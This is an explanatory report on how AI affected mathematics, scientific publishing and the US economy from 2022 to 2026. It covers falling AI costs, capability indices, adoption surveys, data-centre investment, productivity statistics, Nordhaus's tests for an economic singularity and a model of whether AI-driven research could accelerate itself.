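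Some of the results matter for theory but have hardly any practical use. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a faster way to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that this needs about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and had built many other results on that assumption. An internal Anthropic model found a faster method, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. Their version needs about *n*^1.9992 steps, which saves less than 2 per cent of the steps for a list of a billion numbers.

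The rate at which people solve famous problems has plainly risen, but the evidence covers only a few months, so it is unclear how long the rate will stay high. AI companies also have good reason to work on famous problems, so progress on these may overstate progress in mathematics generally. Part of the increase may be a one-time gain from clearing a backlog of problems that the new methods could solve. Four of the seven prize problems, including P versus NP, were still open in late November.

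### More papers on fewer topics

The number of papers is an even worse guide to progress now that AI can write them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its public list for 2027 had 1,665, even though the organisers had limited each author to five. The programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and it now requires a video in which an author explains the work. Some of the extra papers may be excellent, but the count is little help in judging how many.

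The same problem is worse in other fields. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) describes a surge over three years in papers that analyse publicly available health data, many of them with misleading or biologically implausible findings.

Individual scientists seem to gain from using AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI-assisted research as a whole covered a roughly 5 per cent narrower range of topics, apparently because it clusters where data are plentiful. The threefold difference can't all be due to AI, since ambitious scientists in large, well-funded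 groups are likely to take up new tools first. Most of the papers predate chatbots, so AI here largely means older kinds of machine learning.

Bianchini and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result. Papers that used both AI and a supercomputer had a 16 per cent chance of introducing a new term that later authors took up, compared with about 5 per cent for papers that used neither. For papers that used AI alone, the chance was only slightly above 5 per cent. The two findings can both be true, because many scientists can coin new terms while concentrating on the same few subjects. Both studies report correlations, and Bianchini and colleagues warn that more capable researchers may have adopted the technology earlier.

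### Results that need an experiment

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check the answer. Several of the 2026 proofs have versions for Lean, a program that verifies every step of an argument. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail without waiting for anyone. Some physics calculations are nearly as well suited. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3.

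In biology, AI is already fast at the work done on a computer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. In early October nobody yet knew what the system does, and a researcher who had worked at the University of Copenhagen said a team there had already made essentially the same finding. In November OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins, about 11 per cent of which stuck to their targets in laboratory tests. This is useful, but sticking to a target is only an early step towards a drug.

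Robots can take over some of the laboratory work as well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a machine that King's group built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam formed hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with robotic equipment and revised its conclusions. A later machine, Eve, screened possible drugs in a similar way, and many chemistry and materials science laboratories now use similar systems. King believes that AI is the only feasible way to make science much more productive, and that the remaining difficulty is joining the separate parts into one system.

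Scientists can get by with far fewer experiments if they choose them well, but each one still takes as long as the material requires. Scannell, writing before the newest AI systems appeared, expected AI to help drug companies only modestly in the near term, because it was advancing fastest in chemistry, where the companies were not short of ideas. For the illnesses that matter most to drug companies, the data were too poor to train a reliable model. Better AI may get more out of such data, but companies still have to give the drug to people and wait. A trial of whether a cancer drug prolongs life usually lasts years, because researchers have to see how long patients live.

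## Generative AI in the economy, 2022 to 2026

Most businesses can use AI without waiting years for clinical trials, so its effects might appear sooner in the economy than in medicine. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists have almost four years of data. As they did with computers, they can ask how fast the price is falling, how many people use the technology, how much firms spend on it, and whether output per hour is growing faster.

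### The price of a given score

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. For five tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, they worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The cost fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter, which leaves 0.53⁴, or about a thirteenth, of the original cost after a year.

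| What AI has to do | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five tests | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Any score, when a model has just reached it | 66% | 75-fold |
| Any score, two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

One example of falling prices is a multiple-choice science exam at doctoral level. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later a newer model did as well for four hundredths of a cent, so the price had fallen by a factor of more than 700. This example is not typical, because at the average rate of decline the price would have fallen by a factor of less than 50.

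Roodman and Bye put the overall pace of AI progress at six times that of computing. This fits Nordhaus's long-run average, on which a dollar bought 53 per cent more computing each year. At that rate the cost of a calculation halves about every 20 months, while the cost of an AI score halves in just over three months. In computing's fastest decade, from 1985 to 1995, the cost of a calculation took 11 months to halve.

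The comparison somewhat overstates AI's pace relative to earlier computing. Nordhaus tracked the cost of an operation, but Roodman and Bye track the cost of a result, which also falls when somebody finds a method that needs fewer operations. For the same reason, the cost of playing chess at Garry Kasparov's level fell faster than the cost of a calculation. AI chips have improved at an ordinary pace. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, which on a logarithmic scale explains only about a sixth of the fall in AI's price. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Together, chips and algorithms would make AI about 4.5 times cheaper each year. The remaining fall, nearly threefold a year, must come from something else, such as competition driving down the price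 of abilities that are no longer new, or from differences in how the studies measured progress.

Other estimates of the fall in price vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. It also finds that the cost of running the most capable models rises 3- to 18-fold each year. A firm that always buys the best model may therefore see its bill rise even as the price of what last year's models could do falls.

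Nils Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that investors are subsidising the price, because AI companies sell at a loss. The subsidy may well lower prices, but a constant subsidy would not make them fall every year. To explain a 13-fold yearly fall over three years on its own, it would have to grow until customers paid about one two-thousandth of the cost. Another commenter made the better point that a business also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results. The cost of finished work has therefore probably fallen much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score.

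Rougher evidence suggests that the 13-fold rate goes back to late 2021. If so, AI has been getting cheaper far faster than computers ever did, but there is no sign that the rate has risen.

### Fourteen points a year

Measuring ability is harder than measuring price, because old models never took the newest tests and new models get almost everything right on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, using whichever values best fit all the known scores. In outline,

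expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

*A* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should get half the marks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets the scale by assigning Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind. This is a real acceleration and has lasted for two years, but the older trend is a short one to compare it with, since it starts with GPT-4 in March 2023.

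The index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since then, without accelerating further. It is logarithmic, like the Elo ratings used in chess, so a straight line on it means exponential growth in a model's odds of success on a given test.

In November 2026 Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. The record in June had been 162, and at the trend rate of 14 points a year the best model would have reached about 168 by November, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead. That could be the start of a second acceleration, but June's score had a margin of error of about plus or minus three points, and Epoch changed how it calculates the scores a few days before the new model came out. Several more scores above the earlier trend would be much better evidence.

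The progress has not been self-sustaining in Good's sense either, because the companies have been putting in far more money and computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, and that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. As in weather forecasting, a steady gain in points has come with exponential growth in the resources used to produce it. Nobody knows how much of the gain would continue if spending levelled off.

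A model can also score highly without being able to do a job well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two at the top of the index. This may help explain why the economic figures have moved so much less than the scores.

### Trying it and relying on it

People adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet. In surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Internet use had reached 20 per cent after two years. Personal computer use was at 20 per cent after three years, the earliest point for which there are figures.

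Generative AI spread faster than the personal computer partly because people already had the devices they needed and knew how to use them. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive computer and then learn to use it. Forty years later, anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free in a minute. But someone who has paid for a computer will probably use it, whereas someone who has tried a chatbot may never go back to it. The number of people who have tried AI is therefore a poor guide to how much work people do with it.

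The figures for regular use are much lower. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the same economists report that 45 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in late 2024. Among people with jobs, 27 per cent had used it for work in the previous week, and 10 per cent used it every working day. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts overall use at 62 per cent in May 2026. Nearly nine in ten users used it every week, but only a quarter used it daily, about 15 per cent of everyone surveyed. Two survey series show use at work still climbing towards 50 per cent, while another shows a fall.

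Use at work is also a fairer basis for comparing AI with computers. In the surveys behind Alan Krueger's study of computers and pay, about a quarter of American workers used a computer in their jobs in 1984, and 37 per cent did in 1989. The share of workers using AI in their jobs in late 2024 was about the same as the share using computers in 1984, eleven years before productivity growth picked up.

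The most direct evidence from inside companies is *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia that Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in February 2026. About 70 per cent of the executives' firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. More than 80 per cent said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or headcount over the previous three years.

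An hour and a half is less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. If AI let people do three hours' work in that time, their output would rise by about 4 per cent. That would be a useful gain, but an executive might easily miss it, and could not separate it from other changes over three years. The survey is therefore good evidence against large gains in most firms but weak evidence against small ones. Executives are also not typical workers, since programmers and customer-service staff may use AI for much of the day.

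The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the following three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. If they are right, the annual gain would be about a third of the extra annual growth from 1995 to 2004.

An average near zero can hide large gains and losses. Jason Furman of Harvard, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told 冯 in July 2026 that companies fall into three groups. Most have not really begun to use AI. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but have no results yet, so their output per hour has fallen. Perhaps 10 per cent, by his impression rather than any measurement, have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. The second group is at the bottom of the J-curve that Brynjolfsson and colleagues described for computers. Furman expects the other firms to follow the successful ones, and thinks productivity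 would rise even if the models never improved again.

### What the data centres add

AI has already clearly affected the economy through the construction of data centres, which house the chips that run the models. This adds to demand for chips, construction and power, and would do so even if nobody ever found a use for the models. AI raises productivity, by contrast, only when people produce more per hour with it than they did without it.

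Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP). That is already a larger share than went to telephone and fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, which would also exceed the shares spent during the railway and motorway booms.

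The effect on GDP has been much smaller than the spending because the United States imports most of the equipment. If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports, so GDP doesn't change. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75 per cent of this extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 per cent of GDP for American producers. He then uses the Federal Reserve staff's large model of the economy to estimate how the rest of the economy would respond to the extra spending.

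| Simulation | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and the rise in share prices, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres alone by the end of 2028, if extra spending stays at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centres alone by the end of 2028, if it keeps growing by half a per cent of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

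When share prices rise, shareholders feel richer and spend more. This would reverse if the boom ended. In the model, losing both the construction and the share price gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year and a quarter of a point the year after. Furman points out that this is one model and that its households and firms base their expectations on past patterns, not on what they think AI will be able to do.

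Furman also calculated that without investment in data centres and information-processing technology, the economy would hardly have grown in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). This much larger figure removes the investment from GDP but does not add back the imports that came with it. It also treats the money, workers and electricity as if they would otherwise have gone unused. Without the boom, interest rates would probably have been lower and other firms would have built more. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. The estimate of 0.3 per cent is the better guide to what the construction has added.

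*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. The paper argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In its model, productivity in the AI industry must rise about 2.7-fold to justify spending on this scale. The spending shows that the companies are confident, but it is weaker evidence that their investment will succeed. Investors in fibre-optic cable were also confident in 1999, and many of them lost their money.

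### Output per hour since 2022

American productivity has grown faster in the 2020s than in the decade before. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm business grew by an average of 2.3 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5 per cent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. The new rate is close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947, but well below the roughly 3 per cent of the surge after 1995.

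Quarterly figures for US productivity growth have been erratic. Newsroom America gives the first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 as an annual rate of 1.4 per cent. Its *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a first estimate of 3.6 per cent for the third quarter, which the bureau has since raised to 4.9 per cent. Output grew at that rate while hours worked did not change. Productivity was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier.

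One strong quarter of productivity growth means little, and the figure may still be revised. Early in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 per cent. It has since called its latest figure, 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020, so it must have revised the earlier one down. The early 2026 revisions raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, because people had worked fewer hours than first estimated.

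Productivity growth has picked up in the official data, but the cause is disputed. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the argument for AI as the cause made by Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous ten years. He thinks the economy is moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it.

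Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve disagree. They judge that most of the rise in productivity growth came before generative AI could have caused it, and that AI's effect on the national figures has been small so far. Average productivity growth since 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT was released and a pandemic that temporarily put millions of low-paid people out of work, which raised average output per hour without making anyone more productive. They do expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but think most of the change is still to come.

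The San Francisco Fed publishes Fernald's measure of total factor productivity (TFP), which adjusts for how hard firms are working their staff and machines. The adjustment matters more than usual in 2026 because data centres and rising share prices have been adding to demand in an economy already near full employment.

CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the boom disappears after an adjustment of this kind. A separate adjustment based on hours gives the same result, and CSIS finds that the data look nothing like those of the internet boom. Ilian Mihov of INSEAD reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method. In July, before the strong third quarter, he told 冯 that growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 had not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling in 2026.

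Their evidence makes it doubtful that better technology caused most of the pickup, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. If firms are spending many hours learning to use AI, the J-curve implies that measured TFP will be too low for now.

Furman is between the two sides. In July he guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Growth of 2.3 per cent a year instead of 1.5 per cent over that period leaves output per hour about 5 per cent higher, so on his estimate AI accounts for roughly a tenth of the improvement. By November he saw signs of gains "if you squint", but he called them debatable and not large.

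The pattern across industries slightly supports the case that AI has raised productivity growth. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by only 0.3 per cent a year after 2019, hardly better than before, so nearly all of the pickup must have happened in other industries, where the effects of a technology that writes text and code are most likely to appear first. But remote working and a wave of new businesses would also have made a difference there, and both began before ChatGPT. Stiroh settled a similar argument about computers by comparing the industries that used them most with the rest, and the same comparison for AI would be more informative than another quarter of national figures.

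### What four years can tell

American productivity growth was still slow in 1985, four years after IBM's personal computer went on sale, and it stayed slow for another ten years. Computers eventually mattered, but they did not make growth permanently faster. No one could have predicted either outcome from the figures for those first four years. Weak results from AI so far are likewise to be expected whether or not it has a large effect later.

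Part of the difficulty is simple statistics. Suppose productivity growth in a single year typically differs from its long-run average by *v* percentage points, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Averaging over several years makes this noise smaller, in proportion to the square root of the number of years. If AI adds *g* points a year, and a convincing result has to be twice the size of the noise, economists need about

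(2*v* / *g*)² years

of data. A reasonable value for *v* is 1.5 points. An effect as large as the surge after 1995, which was also about 1.5 points, would then take four years to detect. An effect of one point would take nine years, and one of half a point would take 36. These are minimum figures, because they assume that economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

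The national figures therefore set a rough upper limit on AI's effect. Even if AI caused all of the improvement since 2019, it would have added only 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, about half as much as the surge after 1995. Its true effect could be larger only if something else had been holding productivity back at the same time. An effect of a quarter of a point a year would be very good for most inventions, but it would be undetectable in these figures.

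AI may also show its effects sooner than computers did, because firms already own the phones, laptops and networks that people need to use it. But firms still have to decide which jobs to give it, check its output and reorganise work around it, and those were the slow steps with computers and electric motors. Models that can do a day's work without supervision might shorten some of these steps, but most firms have had such models for only a few months. The productivity figures stop at September 2026, so they mostly reflect what people did with weaker models.

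## The conditions under which cheap computing or AI would make growth accelerate

Four years of productivity figures cannot show whether AI will eventually make growth accelerate, but economists can work out the conditions that would require. Acceleration in the economy as a whole depends mainly on how easily computers can replace workers, while in AI research it depends mainly on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers make the next one.

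### Computers as a substitute for labour

Nordhaus asked when an intelligence explosion like the one Good described could make growth accelerate across the whole economy. In Nordhaus's model, the economy makes a single product from labour and "information capital" (computers and software). Labour grows slowly or not at all. Information capital becomes more productive by a fixed percentage each year, and people invest a fixed share of output in more of it.

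When computing gets cheaper relative to labour, firms' spending on it can rise or fall relative to wages, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the relative price of computing falls by 10 per cent and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5 per cent more computing per worker, so their spending on it rises relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only about 8 per cent more, so their relative spending falls.

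The growth-accounting formula then becomes:

growth of output = *α* × (*h* + growth of capital) + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour

Here *α* is capital's share of income and *h* is the yearly improvement in its technology. The share changes over time according to

*α* / (1 − *α*) = constant × (effective capital / labour)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

where *σ* is the elasticity and effective capital is the stock of machines adjusted for how much they have improved. If *σ* is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2. Each doubling of effective capital per worker then raises capital's income by about 15 per cent relative to wages. If *σ* is 0.8, each doubling lowers it by about 16 per cent. These small shifts add up to completely different futures:

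| Elasticity | Capital's share of income | Growth of output per worker in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |
| Exactly 1 | Stays the same | Steady, at *αh*/(1 − *α*) |
| Above 1 | Rises towards 100% | Rises without limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between computers and labour is below one, labour limits growth. Even if computers keep improving by 10 per cent a year for ever, firms spend so little on them that the improvement hardly affects total output.

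Above one, production eventually needs almost nothing but capital, and the growth rate approaches

*h* + *s* × (output / capital)

where *s* is the share of output that people invest. Output per unit of capital itself grows at the rate *h*, so the growth rate keeps rising. For example, suppose *h* is 10 per cent, people invest a fifth of output, and each dollar of capital produces 50 cents a year. Growth is then 10 + 10 = 20 per cent a year. After about seven years a dollar of capital produces a dollar a year, and growth is 30 per cent. After another seven it is 50 per cent.

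Nordhaus simulated the approach to this stage with a constant labour force, technology that improves by 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages rise too, by 200 per cent a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income is falling towards zero. The onset is slow because capital's share of income first has to become very large. Growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time that share passes 80 per cent.

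Consumers could also raise growth by spending a larger share of their money on whatever computing makes cheap. The effect would be weaker, since growth could rise no higher than the rate in the fastest-improving industry. Nordhaus looked at up to 89 categories of American consumer spending between 1929 and 2012 and found that the categories whose prices fell most tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending over time. This shift has slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

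### Six tests on American data

If the economy were on the explosive path, several statistics should show it long before growth reached 20 per cent a year. Nordhaus checks six of them in his 2017 draft, using data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

| Test | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Estimates from about 0.7 to 1.25 | Ambiguous |
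| Productivity growth is rising | Total factor productivity (TFP) growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
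| TFP growth is accelerating outside the IT industries | No general acceleration between 1987 and 2014 | Negative |

The shares of information capital combine information-processing equipment with intellectual property, which includes research and films as well as software.

The sixth test looks for progress that official statistics have missed. If an airline's computers improve greatly and statisticians don't notice, the airline appears to carry more passengers with the same inputs, so its measured TFP jumps. Nordhaus looked for such jumps across American industry and found only one exceptional performer, the computer and electronics industry, whose TFP grew about 8 per cent a year.

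The model's prediction depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one, and Nordhaus could not establish which. He writes that on this question "the data speak softly if at all". When he assumed that technology had favoured neither capital nor labour, figures for 1948 to 2014 gave an estimate of 1.08, which implies an eventual explosion in growth. When he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them, the same figures gave 0.66, which implies stagnation.

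The 2021 version, published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, has the same six tests, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), and also concludes that the singularity is not near. Nordhaus calls this conclusion tentative in the opening pages, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, and offers the tests as a source of early warnings.

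### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of the tests every month, along with several indicators of its own. In July 2026 it rated six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of an economic transformation and two as strong evidence. Growth in output, output per hour and TFP were all neutral, and the Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

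Productivity growth has picked up since Nordhaus wrote, to an average of 2.3 per cent a year since 2019, but the details don't suggest that machines are replacing workers. CSIS found that labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly in the years up to 2025 than in 2013–19, while output growth hardly changed. That alone could mean that technology was replacing workers, but capital input also grew more slowly, and in Nordhaus's model an economy moves towards explosive growth by using more capital for each worker. CSIS suggests that firms may instead have been shedding workers they had kept on through the downturn.

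Capital's share of income is one of the two indicators with strong evidence. The Lab compares recent figures with simulations in which every trend stopped in 2010, and calls the evidence strong if the latest figures are higher than 95 per cent of the simulated ones. A share that has kept rising at its old pace can therefore qualify without accelerating. By the Lab's own description, this is true of both capital's share and the other strong indicator, the share of software and research in business assets.

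Tariffs may have exaggerated the latest rise in capital's share. Customs duties are part of the value of what firms sell, but neither workers nor owners receive them. If statisticians leave them in the total, labour's share falls when tariffs go up, and capital appears to gain. Haver Analytics excludes them and finds that, up to the first quarter of 2026, the widely expected sharp fall in labour's share from AI "hasn't happened yet".

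Information capital looks a little stronger than it did in 2014. Information-processing equipment has returned to its early-2000s share of business equipment, probably in part because of data centres. This shows that firms are buying a lot of computers, as they did in 1999.

The Lab has dropped the test based on the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. If each machine keeps producing more, the ratio should fall. Nordhaus avoids this by adjusting for quality, so that a machine twice as good counts as two. But even with that adjustment, the ratio in his model levels off once production depends almost entirely on capital, so a rising ratio would be an early sign at best.

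### Why the tests could miss a change

These tests use past data to check whether the economy has been moving towards explosive growth given the elasticity of that period, and the projections to 2100 assume that the same trends continue. Nordhaus sees no reason why the elasticity should stay constant. It depends on what machines can do in place of people, which a new kind of machine can change.

Nordhaus gives piloting as an example. Output per pilot doubles when an airline needs one pilot instead of two, but once a drone needs none, pilots no longer limit the number of flights. Nobody could have used the productivity gains from smaller crews to predict when aircraft would stop needing pilots.

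A change in the elasticity could also greatly shorten the warning. If capital's share is 40 per cent and effective capital per worker grows by about 15 per cent a year, the share takes about 60 years to reach 80 per cent with an elasticity of 1.25. If the elasticity jumped to 3, it would take about 18 years. Statisticians would see the share rising by two or three percentage points a year, but only after the elasticity had changed.

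*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which capital becomes a better substitute for labour as data accumulate. Nordhaus instead assumes that the two are good substitutes from the start, and that capital becomes more productive at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. In the 2026 model, data make machines better at each task. At first, people and machines may do different tasks that depend on each other, so the overall elasticity of substitution is low. As data build up, machines become able to do people's tasks too. Data and capital then speed up each other's growth, and output becomes infinite within a finite time, even if returns to data diminish steeply. Output cannot become infinite in reality, but the model shows that a low elasticity today does not guarantee a low one later.

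The opposite can also happen, because new kinds of work keep appearing. Nordhaus describes a race between automating tasks and inventing new ones, an idea he takes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. By the time software can do the work of 2016, people may be doing jobs that did not exist then. Labour would stop being a bottleneck only if automation outpaced the creation of new tasks across the whole economy, including in work such as nursing and reading bedtime stories to children. Nordhaus thinks truly superintelligent machines would achieve this, because they would also take over the work of automating.

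Participants in a forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, also criticized the tests for using a small amount of fairly short-term data. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* likewise concludes that economic forecasts give no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century. Both points are fair. The tests help show whether an explosion has begun, and so far they show no sign of one, but they are much weaker evidence that one will not begin in the next ten or twenty years.

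### The condition for AI research

Nordhaus's model takes the rate at which computers improve as given. If AI does much of the research that improves AI, that rate could rise. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems add to the effective number of researchers, and those researchers produce better systems.

The chip industry had a similar loop but still needed 18 times as much research effort to keep its pace. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong AI's loop would have to be for progress to accelerate. They define algorithmic efficiency as how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. If efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the computing, or a better one with the same amount.

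More efficient algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They directly make the next improvement easier or, more often, harder to find. They also lead to more capable AI, which helps with the search. With people and computing power held constant, progress keeps accelerating if

(effect of efficiency on new discoveries) + (effect of AI capability on new discoveries × effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

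Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing from a 1 per cent change in another. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency also raises the rate of discovery by 1 per cent, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If it raises the rate of discovery by more, the growth rate goes up, which is the self-sustaining acceleration Good had in mind. If it raises the rate of discovery by less, progress slows unless companies add more researchers or chips.

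Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three quantities that are easier to estimate:

return to research × gain in research effort from AI capability × gain in AI capability from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming both have been tripling each year, the return is 1, which means companies have had to double their research effort each time efficiency doubled to keep up the same pace.

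They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models have been gaining about 14 points a year. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each 1-unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The 6.5 figure looks reasonable because it gives roughly 16 to 18 points a year, not far above the observed 14, when efficiency triples and the computing used for training grows four- to fivefold.

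The remaining quantity is how much more research gets done for each extra point. To satisfy the condition, it has to be at least

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 per cent more effective research per point. At that level, each doubling of efficiency makes AI good enough to roughly double research effort by itself, and companies no longer need to hire anyone to keep the pace.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent reported

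For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues rely on a survey. Anthropic engineers reported in 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, estimates of the benefit were not clearly above zero, and Joel Becker and colleagues found that year that AI slowed down experienced programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

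4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 per cent per point. To meet the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be about tenfold.

On these figures, the loop has about 56 per cent of the strength it would need to make growth accelerate. If each round of improvement leads to another about 56 per cent as large, the rounds add up to about 2.3 times the first. AI could therefore more than double the pace of progress that researchers and chips would achieve without it, but that pace would still depend on companies continuing to add researchers and chips.

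Almost every number in this calculation is weak. The engineers reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A broader survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. The engineers' survey also accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. Even a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity would not make research four times as productive, because research also needs computing for experiments. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and other work rather than final training runs.

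All of these problems except the mismatch between models suggest that the true figure is below 9 per cent. The threshold itself is also uncertain, in both directions. One estimate in the paper has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Research effort may also have been growing faster than the calculation assumes, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Changing these growth rates and keeping everything else the same gives:

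| Growth each year | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|
| Efficiency 3-fold, research effort 3-fold | 15% |
| Efficiency 10-fold, research effort 3-fold | 7% |
| Efficiency 3-fold, research effort 5-fold | 23% |

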